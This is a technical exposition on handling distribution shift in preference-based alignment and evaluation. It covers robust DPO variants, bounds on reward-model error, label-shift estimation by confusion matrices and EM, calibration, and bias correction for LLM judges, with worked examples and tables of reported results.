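$$\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_z\,\ell_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta)\|^2}$$

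The penalty discourages a policy whose loss changes sharply when an example changes slightly. Whether this is the right kind of caution depends on the cost of movement. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this cost may not match what people consider similar.

### What each method allows to change

Two methods with the same radius can prepare a policy for quite different shifts:

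| Method | What can change | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Robust RLHF, reward model stage | Prompts, responses and preferences together | Total variation |
| Robust RLHF, policy stage | Prompts only | Total variation |
| KLDPO and WDPO | Prompts, responses and preferences together | KL or Wasserstein |
| DPO-PRO | Preferences only | Chi-squared |
| TPO | Groups, prompts and preferences, each with its own radius | Wasserstein |

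The first two rows come from *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025), which mainly addresses changes in prompts. Its robust reward model and robust version of DPO also allow whole comparisons to change. The radius limits the total variation, which is the share of the data that must move to turn one distribution into another. In a batch of ten pairs with a radius of 0.2, the algorithm moves all the weight of the two pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest, which then counts three times as much as usual. With a radius of 1, it can put all the weight on one pair.

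DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leaves prompts and responses alone. It starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that annotators prefer one response, obtained from several votes or a model's score. If the policy currently favors that response, the worst probability within the chi-squared radius is

$$\hat p = \max\big(0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big)$$

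and training simply uses $\hat p$ in place of $q$. If the policy favors the other response, the square root is added instead, up to a maximum of 1. With a radius of 0.1, a 70% preference becomes 55%, and a 60% preference becomes 45%. In the second case the worst-case majority always opposes the policy's current choice, so the loss is lowest when the policy has no preference at all. At this radius, DPO-PRO learns a preference only if more than about 65% of annotators agree. This seems sensible for a change in annotator mix, since a narrow majority is easier to reverse than a wide one. A single yes-or-no label gives $q=1$, however, and the method then becomes ordinary DPO unless the developer softens the label first.

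Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, divide the possible shift into three parts. For groups, TPO raises the weight of those with the highest loss. For prompts, it moves each prompt's numerical representation a little in the direction that increases the loss. For preferences, it allows a fraction $\rho_S$ of labels to flip, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} + \rho_S\max(0, M)$$

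Here $M$ is the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses. In ordinary DPO with one label per pair, the loss always falls as this difference grows. When $\rho_S$ is 0.1, the best difference is $\log 9$, about 2.20, which corresponds to 90% confidence. TPO holds the response pairs fixed, so it doesn't cover the shift that an improving policy causes.

Under all of these methods, the ranking for any given mix of annotators still follows the Borda count. Robust training only hedges between possible mixes.

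### When the tasks change

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences, and tested it on that dataset and on others. HHH Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, MT-Bench contains conversations, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. The first row shows the results of ordinary training.

| Radius | Reward model: RewardBench (%) | DPO: Unified-Feedback (%) | DPO: HHH Alignment (%) | DPO: MT-Bench (%) |
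|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best reward model gains 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Most of its improvement in reasoning comes from one of seven subsets, on which the ordinary model did no better than chance. The reward model gets much worse at larger radii.

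Robust DPO improves more, but it also improves by up to 3.6 points on Unified-Feedback, where nothing has shifted. If it mainly protected against new tasks, one would expect little gain there, or even a loss. Paying more attention to difficult pairs may simply have trained this model better. In a smaller PPO experiment, a radius of 0.1 raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment and from 59.9% to 61.6% on MT-Bench, and left it at 59.8% on Unified-Feedback. Every larger radius did slightly worse than ordinary PPO on MT-Bench.

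Xu and colleagues trained Llama models on preferences from a reward model and tested them on standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, switching from ordinary DPO to KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. The large gains probably reflect a weak baseline more than the benefit of KLDPO. In Jian and Yang's experiments with the same base model and reward model, ordinary DPO already scored 75.4% on instruction following and 19.5% on mathematics. Their robust method raised the instruction-following score to as much as 79.6% and barely changed most of the other scores. The two ordinary DPO runs used different data and training lengths, and these differences evidently affected the mathematics score more than robustness did.

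### When the preferences change

Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed only the standard of judgment. They trained GPT-2 on preferences from a blend of two scores, 10% for anger and 90% for fear, and then evaluated it on blends with more anger. DPO did best when the blend stayed close to the one in training, but it got much worse as the blend moved away, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and overtook it. Robust training is supposed to work this way, giving up a little performance when the blend stays the same in order to do better when it shifts.

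A second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, trained on equal blends of two quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated on five scores, three of which were not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. However, all models were trained for four epochs, and DPO did best after two in the benchmark experiment with the same base model. Some of the robust methods' advantage may therefore come from protection against overtraining.

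Kim and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the training data and evaluated with the correct preferences. They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, and Llama 3 8B on a public health task in which the model writes rules for allocating a limited number of phone calls among mothers. DrDPO is an earlier robust method for noisy preferences.

| Task and share of labels flipped | DPO (%) | DrDPO (%) | DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 (%) | DPO-PRO, radius 0.1 (%) |
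|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, none | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 27.2 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, 60% | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 |
| Public health, none | 55.0 | 40.0 | – | 35.3 |
| Public health, 30% | 45.0 | 54.8 | – | 63.9 |

The figures are win rates, judged by a reward model for UltraFeedback and by a language model for public health. According to the paper's text, DPO-PRO beats the baselines on UltraFeedback at every noise level, but in the figures both baselines beat it at 30% noise. Its advantage at 60% noise is also less impressive than it looks, because a policy does better by learning less from the labels when most of them are wrong, and a larger radius makes it learn less.

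On the public health task, DPO-PRO lost by 20 points with clean labels and won by 19 with noisy ones. It also did far better with noisy labels than with clean ones, which robustness can't explain. The preference data cover only 190 instructions, so chance may have had a large effect.

Jian and Yang ran similar tests on TPO with Llama-3.2-1B. When they flipped labels at random, a method designed for random flips did best, and TPO generally beat DPO. When they flipped the labels of the clearest pairs, TPO did best at high flip rates.

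### Several shifts at once

Jian and Yang also provide the most complete comparison of shifted and unshifted performance. Using the same emotion data as Xu and colleagues, they changed the shares of six clusters of examples, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, changed the blend of two reward scores, or did all three. These are average accuracies for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Method | No shift (%) | Groups (%) | Prompts (%) | Preferences (%) | All three (%) |
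|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 81.8 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 84.4 |
| TPO, preferences only | 85.6 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.3 |

Full TPO gains about two to three points when the mix changes. When the mix stays the same, it loses no points and raises accuracy on the worst-served group from 77.8% to 85.1%.

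The partial versions fit the theory less well. When preferences change, protection against new prompts works better than protection against new preferences. When the groups change, all three partial versions do about equally well. The components seem to help mostly as general restraints on training, so each radius may not protect against the shift it is named after.

The benefit also depends on the base model. With Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary DPO lost less than two points under any shift, and WDPO did worse than DPO in every condition, shifted or not. Full TPO again had the best average accuracy throughout.

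### The cost of preparing for the wrong shift

Worst-case training can waste effort on a shift that never happens. Kim and colleagues object that methods that let the whole joint distribution change can give a lot of weight to prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Their own method, DPO-PRO, protects only against changes in preferences. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, while disagreement between people remains however much data one collects. That is a good argument about training data, but users choose the prompts after release, and DPO-PRO does not protect against a new task mix.

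Jian and Yang give each kind of shift its own radius, so a developer can set any of them to zero. This avoids unwanted protection but leaves the developer with more radii to choose.

A wrong radius can do serious harm, as the collapse of Mandal and colleagues' reward model shows. The robust method in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) fits the correct preferences less well than the ordinary method, which the paper treats as an intended trade-off, but it had a lower worst-case loss in all ten paired runs at every level of error tested. The radius was chosen using validation data with simulated errors, and the paper warns that this is not a rule for deployment. It suggests instead choosing the radius by performance on shifted validation data, the level of disagreement among annotators, or the application's tolerance for risk.

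Past changes in the task mix can also guide the choice of radius. If coding rose from 20% to 35% of requests last year, a radius of 0.15 over the task mix would cover another change of that size. The same calculation doesn't work for individual prompts. Requests from two different months share almost no exact wording, so the measured total variation between them is close to its maximum of 1. A radius of 0.15 over individual pairs would include the change in coding, but it would also let training move 15% of the weight to the most difficult or worst-labeled pairs. A radius over tasks or groups is easier to justify and probably reduces performance less.

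The developer also has to judge how likely the shift is. If the public health results were reliable, DPO-PRO would be the better choice only when the chance of noisy labels exceeded 51%, because it lost slightly more with clean labels than it gained with noisy ones. In the emotion tests, full TPO did at least as well as DPO even when there was no shift, so choosing it there would not depend on this judgment.

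Robust training may also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in their robust policy's parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while ordinary DPO's shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data under the first guarantee and four times as much under the second. They leave open whether a better proof would remove the difference. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) obtains a faster rate for a related method and says its analysis should extend to DPO under some further conditions. The slow rate may therefore be a weakness of Xu and colleagues' proof.

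### What more data can repair

More data of the right kind can sometimes replace both remedies. Tang and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's measured performance and its true performance in use by the sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta T)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nk}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}} \;+\; \underbrace{C\,\varepsilon}_{\text{reward shift}} \;+\; \underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,|\log\rho|-T)\big]}_{\text{clipping}}$$

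The evaluation uses $n$ prompts with $k$ responses each, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The second term is the bound on reward model error from the first section, where $\varepsilon$ is the error on the training data and $C$ is the coefficient for the shift. The last term arises because developers often limit extreme log ratios to a threshold $T$ when they estimate the KL penalty. $\rho$ is again the factor by which training has changed a response's probability.

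More prompts and responses reduce only the first term, the sampling term. With $\beta$ at 0.05, $T$ at 10 and $\delta$ at 0.05, it is 0.14 for 1,000 prompts with four responses each, and 0.014 for 100,000 prompts. The reward shift term is the same in both cases, so a developer who evaluated the policy on millions of prompts would still be measuring the wrong reward, though precisely. Extra responses to the same prompts help less than extra prompts, because they leave the first square root unchanged.

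New preference data can reduce the second term by lowering $\varepsilon$ or $C$. More comparisons from the old distribution can lower $\varepsilon$, as long as the reward model is flexible enough to use them, and comparisons that resemble deployment lower $C$. In the earlier example, where coding is 10% of the old data and 50% of new requests, the change in tasks alone gives a coefficient of 1.67. If the developer collects enough coding comparisons to raise their share to 30%, the coefficient falls to 1.09. If a task in the new requests is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite, however many comparisons the developer collects on other tasks.

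The bound predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. By a standard inequality, $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of the deployment distribution from the reward model's training distribution. A divergence of 10 makes $C$ at least 148. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the bound then allows an error of 14.8 on a reward between 0 and 1. Some policies in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues reached divergences well above 10 and still improved. Tang and colleagues note that $\varepsilon$ usually can't be observed from pairwise labels, so a developer can't calculate the bound for a real system. They give no rule for how many preference labels to buy.

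More labels from the same annotators can't correct for a change in whose preferences matter. The error $\varepsilon$ measures distance from a fixed target reward. If users judge responses differently from the annotators, more labels bring the reward model closer to the annotators' preferences, and its error for users levels off at the difference between the two groups. Reducing that error further requires judgments from the users or from people who share their standards.

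## Estimating a new base rate without labels

A developer who knows the new base rate can correct a classifier's scores for it with one multiplication. New verdicts are slow to collect, and the ones that users volunteer come from an unrepresentative minority. But a deployed model produces many unlabelled responses, and a classifier can score them all. If the change is label shift, those scores are enough to estimate the new share of acceptable responses.

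### Working back from the pass rate

Suppose that a developer has tested a reward classifier on labelled responses it didn't train on, and that it passes 90% of the acceptable ones and 20% of the unacceptable ones. In deployment it passes 34% of all responses. If a share $q$ of these is acceptable, then

$$0.9\,q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.34, \qquad q = \frac{0.34-0.2}{0.9-0.2} = 0.2$$

Of every 100 responses, the classifier passes 18 of the 20 acceptable ones and 16 of the 80 unacceptable ones. Using the pass rate as the base rate would therefore give 34% instead of 20%. If half of the labelled responses were acceptable, the base rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, as in the first section, and the importance weights are 0.4 for acceptable responses and 1.6 for unacceptable ones.

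Epidemiologists were already making this kind of calculation for screening tests in 1966. Lipton and colleagues developed it for modern classifiers with any number of labels, under the name black-box shift estimation. Let $\hat y$ be the classifier's decision and $y$ the true label. The share of deployment responses that get decision $i$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(\hat y = i) = \sum_j P_{\text{new}}(\hat y = i \mid y = j)\,P_{\text{new}}(y=j) = \sum_j P_{\text{old}}(\hat y = i,\, y = j)\; w_j$$

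where $w_j$ is the importance weight of label $j$, its new share divided by its old one. The step from new to old probabilities relies on label shift. Since the decision depends only on the prompt and response, the classifier must pass the same fraction of each label as before. In matrix form the equation is $\mu = Cw$, where $C$ is the confusion matrix from the labelled data and $\mu$ lists how often the classifier makes each decision in deployment. With balanced labelled data, the example becomes

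$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.34 \\ 0.66 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the developer finds the weights by inverting the matrix. The method needs only counts of decisions, so the classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, and its own training data can be years old.

### How good the classifier has to be

The classifier must pass acceptable and unacceptable responses at different rates. If it passed half of each, it would pass half of all responses at any base rate, and the matrix would have no inverse. The estimate becomes unreliable well before the two rates are equal, because the calculation divides every error by the gap between them. The table assumes a true acceptable share of 20% and 1,000 unlabelled responses.

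| Acceptable passed (%) | Unacceptable passed (%) | Standard error of the estimate (points) | Error if the second pass rate is really 2 points higher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 40 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 50 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 52 | 50 | 79 | 80 |

More deployment responses reduce the standard error but not the error in the last column, which comes from the labelled data. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove contains both. With $n$ labelled examples, $m$ unlabelled ones and $k$ labels, the squared error of the weights is, with high probability, at most

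$$\frac{K}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the matrix has no inverse. Moving from pass rates of 90% and 20% to 60% and 50% lowers $\sigma$ from 0.35 to 0.05 and so raises the bound about 49-fold. The bound also grows with the weights themselves, which are large for a label that is rare in the labelled data and common in use. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each label when the future mix is unknown.

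Noise can push an estimate below zero. In the example, a pass rate of 15% would imply an acceptable share of −7%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, since a negative weight in training would reward the model for getting an example wrong. It's worth checking first whether noise explains the negative estimate. Under label shift, this classifier's pass rate has to lie between 20% and 90%, and with 1,000 responses, 15% is about four standard errors below that range. A change in the responses within each label is a more likely explanation than noise.

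The same reasoning gives a test for whether the base rate has changed. Under label shift, if the matrix is invertible, the mix of decisions changes if and only if the mix of labels does. A developer can therefore run an ordinary two-sample test on the classifier's outputs for old and new responses. On images of handwritten digits, this test detected when half the examples of one digit had been removed more reliably than a leading test that compared the images directly, and it became more sensitive as the classifier was trained further. Detecting a small change still takes a lot of data. If the acceptable share falls from 50% to 47%, the example classifier's pass rate falls by 2.1 points, which equals two standard errors only after about 2,250 responses.

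A positive test result shows that something has changed, but that may not be the base rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after the test has detected a shift, because correcting when the mix of classes hasn't changed can make the classifier worse.

### Expectation-maximisation

Black-box estimation in its basic form discards most of what a classifier outputs, since a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both count as a pass. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the scores themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing:

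1. Set $q$ to the base rate in the training data.
2. Correct every deployment score from the training base rate to $q$, with the formula for a known base rate.
3. Replace $q$ with the average of the corrected scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $q$ stops changing.

In the running example, suppose the classifier gives only two scores. With balanced training data, 45 of every 55 responses it passes are acceptable, as are 5 of every 45 it fails, so the calibrated scores are 0.82 and 0.11. In deployment, 34% of responses get the higher score.

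| Round | Assumed acceptable share | Corrected score if passed | Corrected score if failed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.82 | 0.11 | 35.2% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 0.71 | 0.06 | 28.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 0.64 | 0.05 | 24.9% |

After seven rounds the estimate is 20.7%, and it converges to 20%. The round 1 average of 35% is too high because the raw scores still reflect the training base rate of 50%. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 35% removes part of that excess, so the next average is lower, and each later round lowers it further. At 20%, the corrected scores are 0.53 and 0.03 and their average is also 20%, so the estimate stops changing.

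Each round raises the likelihood of the unlabelled scores. If $p$ is the training base rate, EM looks for the $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_k \log\left(\frac{s_k}{p}\,q + \frac{1-s_k}{1-p}\,(1-q)\right)$$

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) proved that the function EM maximizes is concave, so any local maximum is also the global one.

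On artificial data with a balanced training set, Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. EM probably did better partly because Saerens and colleagues measured the confusion matrix on the training data. A network usually separates the examples it learned from better than new ones, so the measured pass rates are too far apart, which pulls the estimates towards the middle, as happened here. Lipton and colleagues use held-out data for this reason.

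The correction improved accuracy with either estimate. At a true share of 10%, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6% with EM and to 93.1% with the confusion matrix. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. On a diabetes dataset, EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the new $q$ fits the scores significantly better than the old one, detected the change in all ten runs at every shifted base rate and gave no false alarms when the classes stayed balanced.

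### Why calibration comes first

EM treats a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the response is acceptable. Suppose the example classifier is overconfident and gives 0.95 where it should give 0.82, and 0.02 where it should give 0.11. EM then converges to an estimate of 31% acceptable responses. Black-box estimation still returns 20%, because the classifier passes the same responses as before.

Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate the scores before running EM. Calibration, like measuring a confusion matrix, needs labelled data from the old distribution but none from deployment. The usual method, temperature scaling, multiplies all log-odds by one factor. Alexandari and colleagues also add a constant for each label. The constants matter a great deal because temperature scaling alone leaves much of any constant error in the log-odds. Such an error has the same form as a change in base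 rate, so EM can't separate the two.

They tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, under a strong shift with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. The numbers are the median squared errors of the weights, multiplied by 10,000:

| Method | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling plus constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 79.5 | 69.3 | 2.2 |
| Black-box estimation | 9.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
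| Regularised black-box estimation | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |

Calibration moves EM from clearly worst to clearly best. It hardly affects the two black-box rows, which use average scores instead of pass counts. But on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the regularised method was more accurate than EM under a mild shift with 10,000 images.

Saerens and colleagues start EM from the base rate they count in the training labels, while Alexandari and colleagues start it from the classifier's average score on held-out data from the same source. For the overconfident classifier, the counted rate is 50% and the average score is 53%. On a fresh sample in which nothing has changed, EM would estimate a rise to 54% if it started from 50%, but no change if it started from 53%. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, EM correctly finds no change only if it starts from the average score.

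### Regularised, online and newer versions

The regularised method, from 2019, adds a penalty to black-box estimation that keeps the weights near 1 unless the data clearly support something else, which helps when labelled data are scarce. Alexandari and colleagues tested it on eye scans, with the share of healthy eyes rising from 73% to 90%. With 500 labelled scans and pass counts, the penalty lowered the squared error of the weights from 0.32 to 0.05. With 1,500 scans the error fell from 0.05 to 0.02, and on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 images the penalty made almost no difference. For a weak reward classifier, a penalty of this kind would prevent wild estimates, but it would also understate real changes.

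Base rates often drift after deployment rather than jump. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer moving window then gives a less noisy estimate but uses older data. Suppose the share of acceptable responses is near 20% and rises by one point every 1,000 responses. For the classifier with pass rates of 90% and 20%, the last 1,000 responses give an estimate with a standard error of 2.1 points that lags by half a point. The last 10,000 reduce the standard error to 0.7 points but increase the lag to five. A window of about 2,000 is the best compromise. Online methods update the estimate with each new batch, and the same trade-off applies to the size of each update. A developer who doesn't know how fast the base rate is drifting has to guess or learn the speed from the incoming data.

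Two papers from 2026 improve on the older estimates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* first counts the predicted labels of the responses on which the classifier is most confident. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each score for the running count and adding the most likely label to that count. Because it uses only the most likely label, it needs less exact calibration than EM. On CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected calibration, its error was roughly half that of EM under a moderate shift. Without calibration, regularised black-box estimation was still better under the strongest shift.

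The incremental method assumes an accurate classifier that is nearly certain about most examples. This assumption holds for photographs of ships and frogs but is less likely to hold for judgments of whether an answer is good. In the two-score example, all passed responses get the same label, so the method could return only 0%, 34%, 66% or 100%. A good estimate also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the paper's results, correcting the scores under the strongest shifts raised accuracy slightly but caused the classifier to miss many more examples of the rare classes.

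The other paper deals with uncertainty. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, start from a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and for each decision's share in deployment. If $\underline C$ and $\overline C$ contain the lower and upper ends of the matrix intervals, and $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$ those of the shares, the plausible weights are those that satisfy

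$$\overline C\,w \ge \underline\mu, \qquad \underline C\,w \le \overline\mu, \qquad w \ge 0$$

Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest value of each weight. Earlier work solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers, so the uncertainty grew at each step. Li and colleagues prove that their intervals are never wider than the earlier ones. With 200 or more labels, the earlier intervals were typically almost 2,000 times as wide.

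The guarantee holds for any sample size, but the resulting interval is wide. With 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled responses in the running example, and normal approximations for the individual intervals, the acceptable share could be anywhere from 6% to 35% at 95% confidence. A standard large-sample calculation gives 14% to 26%. The first interval is wider because it allows every entry of the matrix to take its worst-case value at once.

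A range like this is still useful for setting a threshold. If the scores come from a model trained on balanced data, and the developer wants to accept responses that are more likely than not to be acceptable, the cutoff on the raw score is $1-q$, which is between 0.65 and 0.94. Flores and colleagues argue that a classifier needs to be well calibrated only at the thresholds that the plausible base rates imply, and they propose comparing classifiers by their average performance over those base rates.

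### The October 2026 study of decision models

EM needs a training base rate, and a model that answers from a prompt without training on the task has none. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied this problem in models that return a probability for each option in a user-supplied list. They focused on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, and used five public datasets: two of requests to digital assistants and one each of financial news, hate speech and question types.

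Iqbal and colleagues simulated label shift by resampling each test set to 50 randomly drawn mixes of labels. They used Jev's average prediction on a separate set of examples in place of a training base rate, which meant this step required no labels. They then ran EM and measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Dataset | Change in calibration error after EM (points) | 95% interval |
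|---|---|---|
| Financial news | −2.7 | −3.7 to −1.6 |
| Hate speech | −1.8 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| Question types | −1.1 | −2.0 to −0.3 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Assistant requests (HWU64) | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.5 |

Only the results for financial news and hate speech, the datasets on which Jev was worst calibrated to begin with, are significant after correcting for the study's 35 tests. The reductions recurred in five other sets of 50 mixes, which is reassuring because another of the study's results did not. On the original 50 mixes of financial news, Jev's calibration error grew 1.7 points more under shift than a conventional trained classifier's, but over 2,000 mixes the average difference was only 0.4 points.

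The model's average prediction can stand in for the old base rate even when it is far from the true one. Neutral items made up 59.5% of the financial news examples, but Jev's average prediction for that class was 41%. Starting EM from the true shares raised the calibration error under shift from 10.7% to 17.2%, while starting it from Jev's average predictions lowered the error to 8.9%. The old base rate in the correction formula has to be the one built into the scores. If EM starts from the true shares, it treats Jev's constant bias against "neutral" as a change in the news. This goes further than the result of Alexandari and colleagues, whose classifiers had a real training mix and average predictions that differed from it only slightly.

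Calibrating on labelled examples from the old distribution before running EM helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech, EM alone lowered Jev's calibration error under shift from 27.1% to 25.4%, while calibrating first, as Alexandari and colleagues recommend, lowered it to 7.1%. Most of that gain came from correcting errors that Jev made even without shift. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples should probably use them for calibration before trying to estimate the new base rate.

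The shifts did little harm on average. At a confidence threshold that accepted about 80% of Jev's answers, the error rate among accepted financial news answers rose only from 20.5% to 20.9%. But some cases were bad, and one mix raised the error rate on hate speech by 22 points. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that the study is also an easy test for EM, because resampling guarantees label shift.

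### When the scores come from a reward model

None of these experiments used a reward model, and the methods would work with one only under several conditions that real feedback may not meet. One is that the scores must measure acceptability. A reward model trained on pairs gives scores that include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so they have no fixed zero and EM can't use them as probabilities. A developer could fit a curve from scores to verdicts on labelled responses, but the arbitrary constants would remain. A new mix of tasks could then change how many responses score above a fixed threshold, even if their quality stayed the same.

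This estimate is also correct only if the change is label shift, which can't be established from the pass rate because covariate shift could produce the same rate. In the running example, 34% of responses pass, and label shift implies that 20% are acceptable. Under covariate shift, a passed response would still have an 82% chance of being acceptable and a failed one 11%, so the acceptable share would be 35%, the plain average of the scores.

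Richer outputs allow a partial check of whether label shift holds. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the old examples by the estimated weights, then comparing a representation of them, such as a text embedding, with the same representation of the new examples. If label shift holds, the two should match apart from sampling error. A mismatch is good evidence against label shift, but a match on one representation doesn't rule out differences in another.

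An improving policy will often fail this check. The earlier classifier that detects only rudeness initially passed every acceptable response and half of the unacceptable ones. Once training has eliminated the rude responses, the classifier passes everything, so black-box estimation gives an acceptable share of 100%, when the true share is 67%.

Selection by the reward model causes a similar error. If the classifier passes 90% of acceptable responses and 20% of bad ones, and half of all responses are acceptable, it might be used to pick one of four responses, choosing one that passes if any do. About 96% of the selected responses then pass, which implies an impossible acceptable share of 108%. The true share is 79%. The estimate is too high because selection favors the bad responses that the classifier mistakenly passes. A second classifier not used in training or selection would give a better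 estimate, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

The outputs don't show whether the judges' standards have changed. If users became stricter, the share of responses they find acceptable could halve, while the classifier would pass as many as before because the responses are the same.

More unlabelled data won't fix these problems. Li and colleagues tested their method on driving photographs, with Singapore as the old distribution and Boston as the new one. They used the weights to build sets of likely labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Even sets built with the true weights fell short of 90%, a sign that more than the mix of labels had changed. Sets based on their confidence regions did reach 90%, but partly because the regions were wide enough to compensate for some of that other change. The regions narrow as the sample grows, so they compensate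 for less of it.

The alternative is to label a random sample of deployment responses. If the true base rate is 20%, 200 fresh labels give a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The label-free estimate from 1,000 old labels and 1,000 new responses has a standard error of about 3.0 points, assuming label shift holds. Where people can judge a response in a minute or two, labeling 200 responses is the better choice, and the label-free methods are more useful for tracking the base rate between such audits.

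## LLM judges moved from one task to another

Even 200 fresh labels are expensive when an expert has to check each answer, and a developer needs a new sample for every model version and task. Many developers therefore ask a language model whether each answer is acceptable and report the share it accepts. In an experiment in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a small judge model cost about a sixteenth as much per answer as the large model that supplied the reference scores. But a judge makes mistakes, and their effect on the reported share depends on how many of the answers are actually acceptable, so a judge that gives the right figure for one set of answers can be far off on another.

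### The share a judge reports

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper first released in November 2025, use the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a share $\theta$ of the answers is correct, the judge passes

$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$$

When 75% of answers are correct, the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects, so it marks exactly 75% as correct. A developer who checked the judge on such a set would conclude that it measures the share of correct answers perfectly. On a harder task where only 20% of answers are correct, the same judge marks 42% as correct.

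The judge also understates differences. If a model improves from 50% to 60% correct, the reported share rises only from 60% to 66%. The judge multiplies differences by 0.6, which is its pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. This quantity, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often.

Lee and colleagues correct the reported share as in black-box shift estimation, by subtracting $f$, the share of incorrect answers that the judge passes, and dividing the result by $J$. They estimate $f$ and $J$ from answers that people have labelled, and their confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both. They tested this on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human-labelled comparisons for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated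 win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

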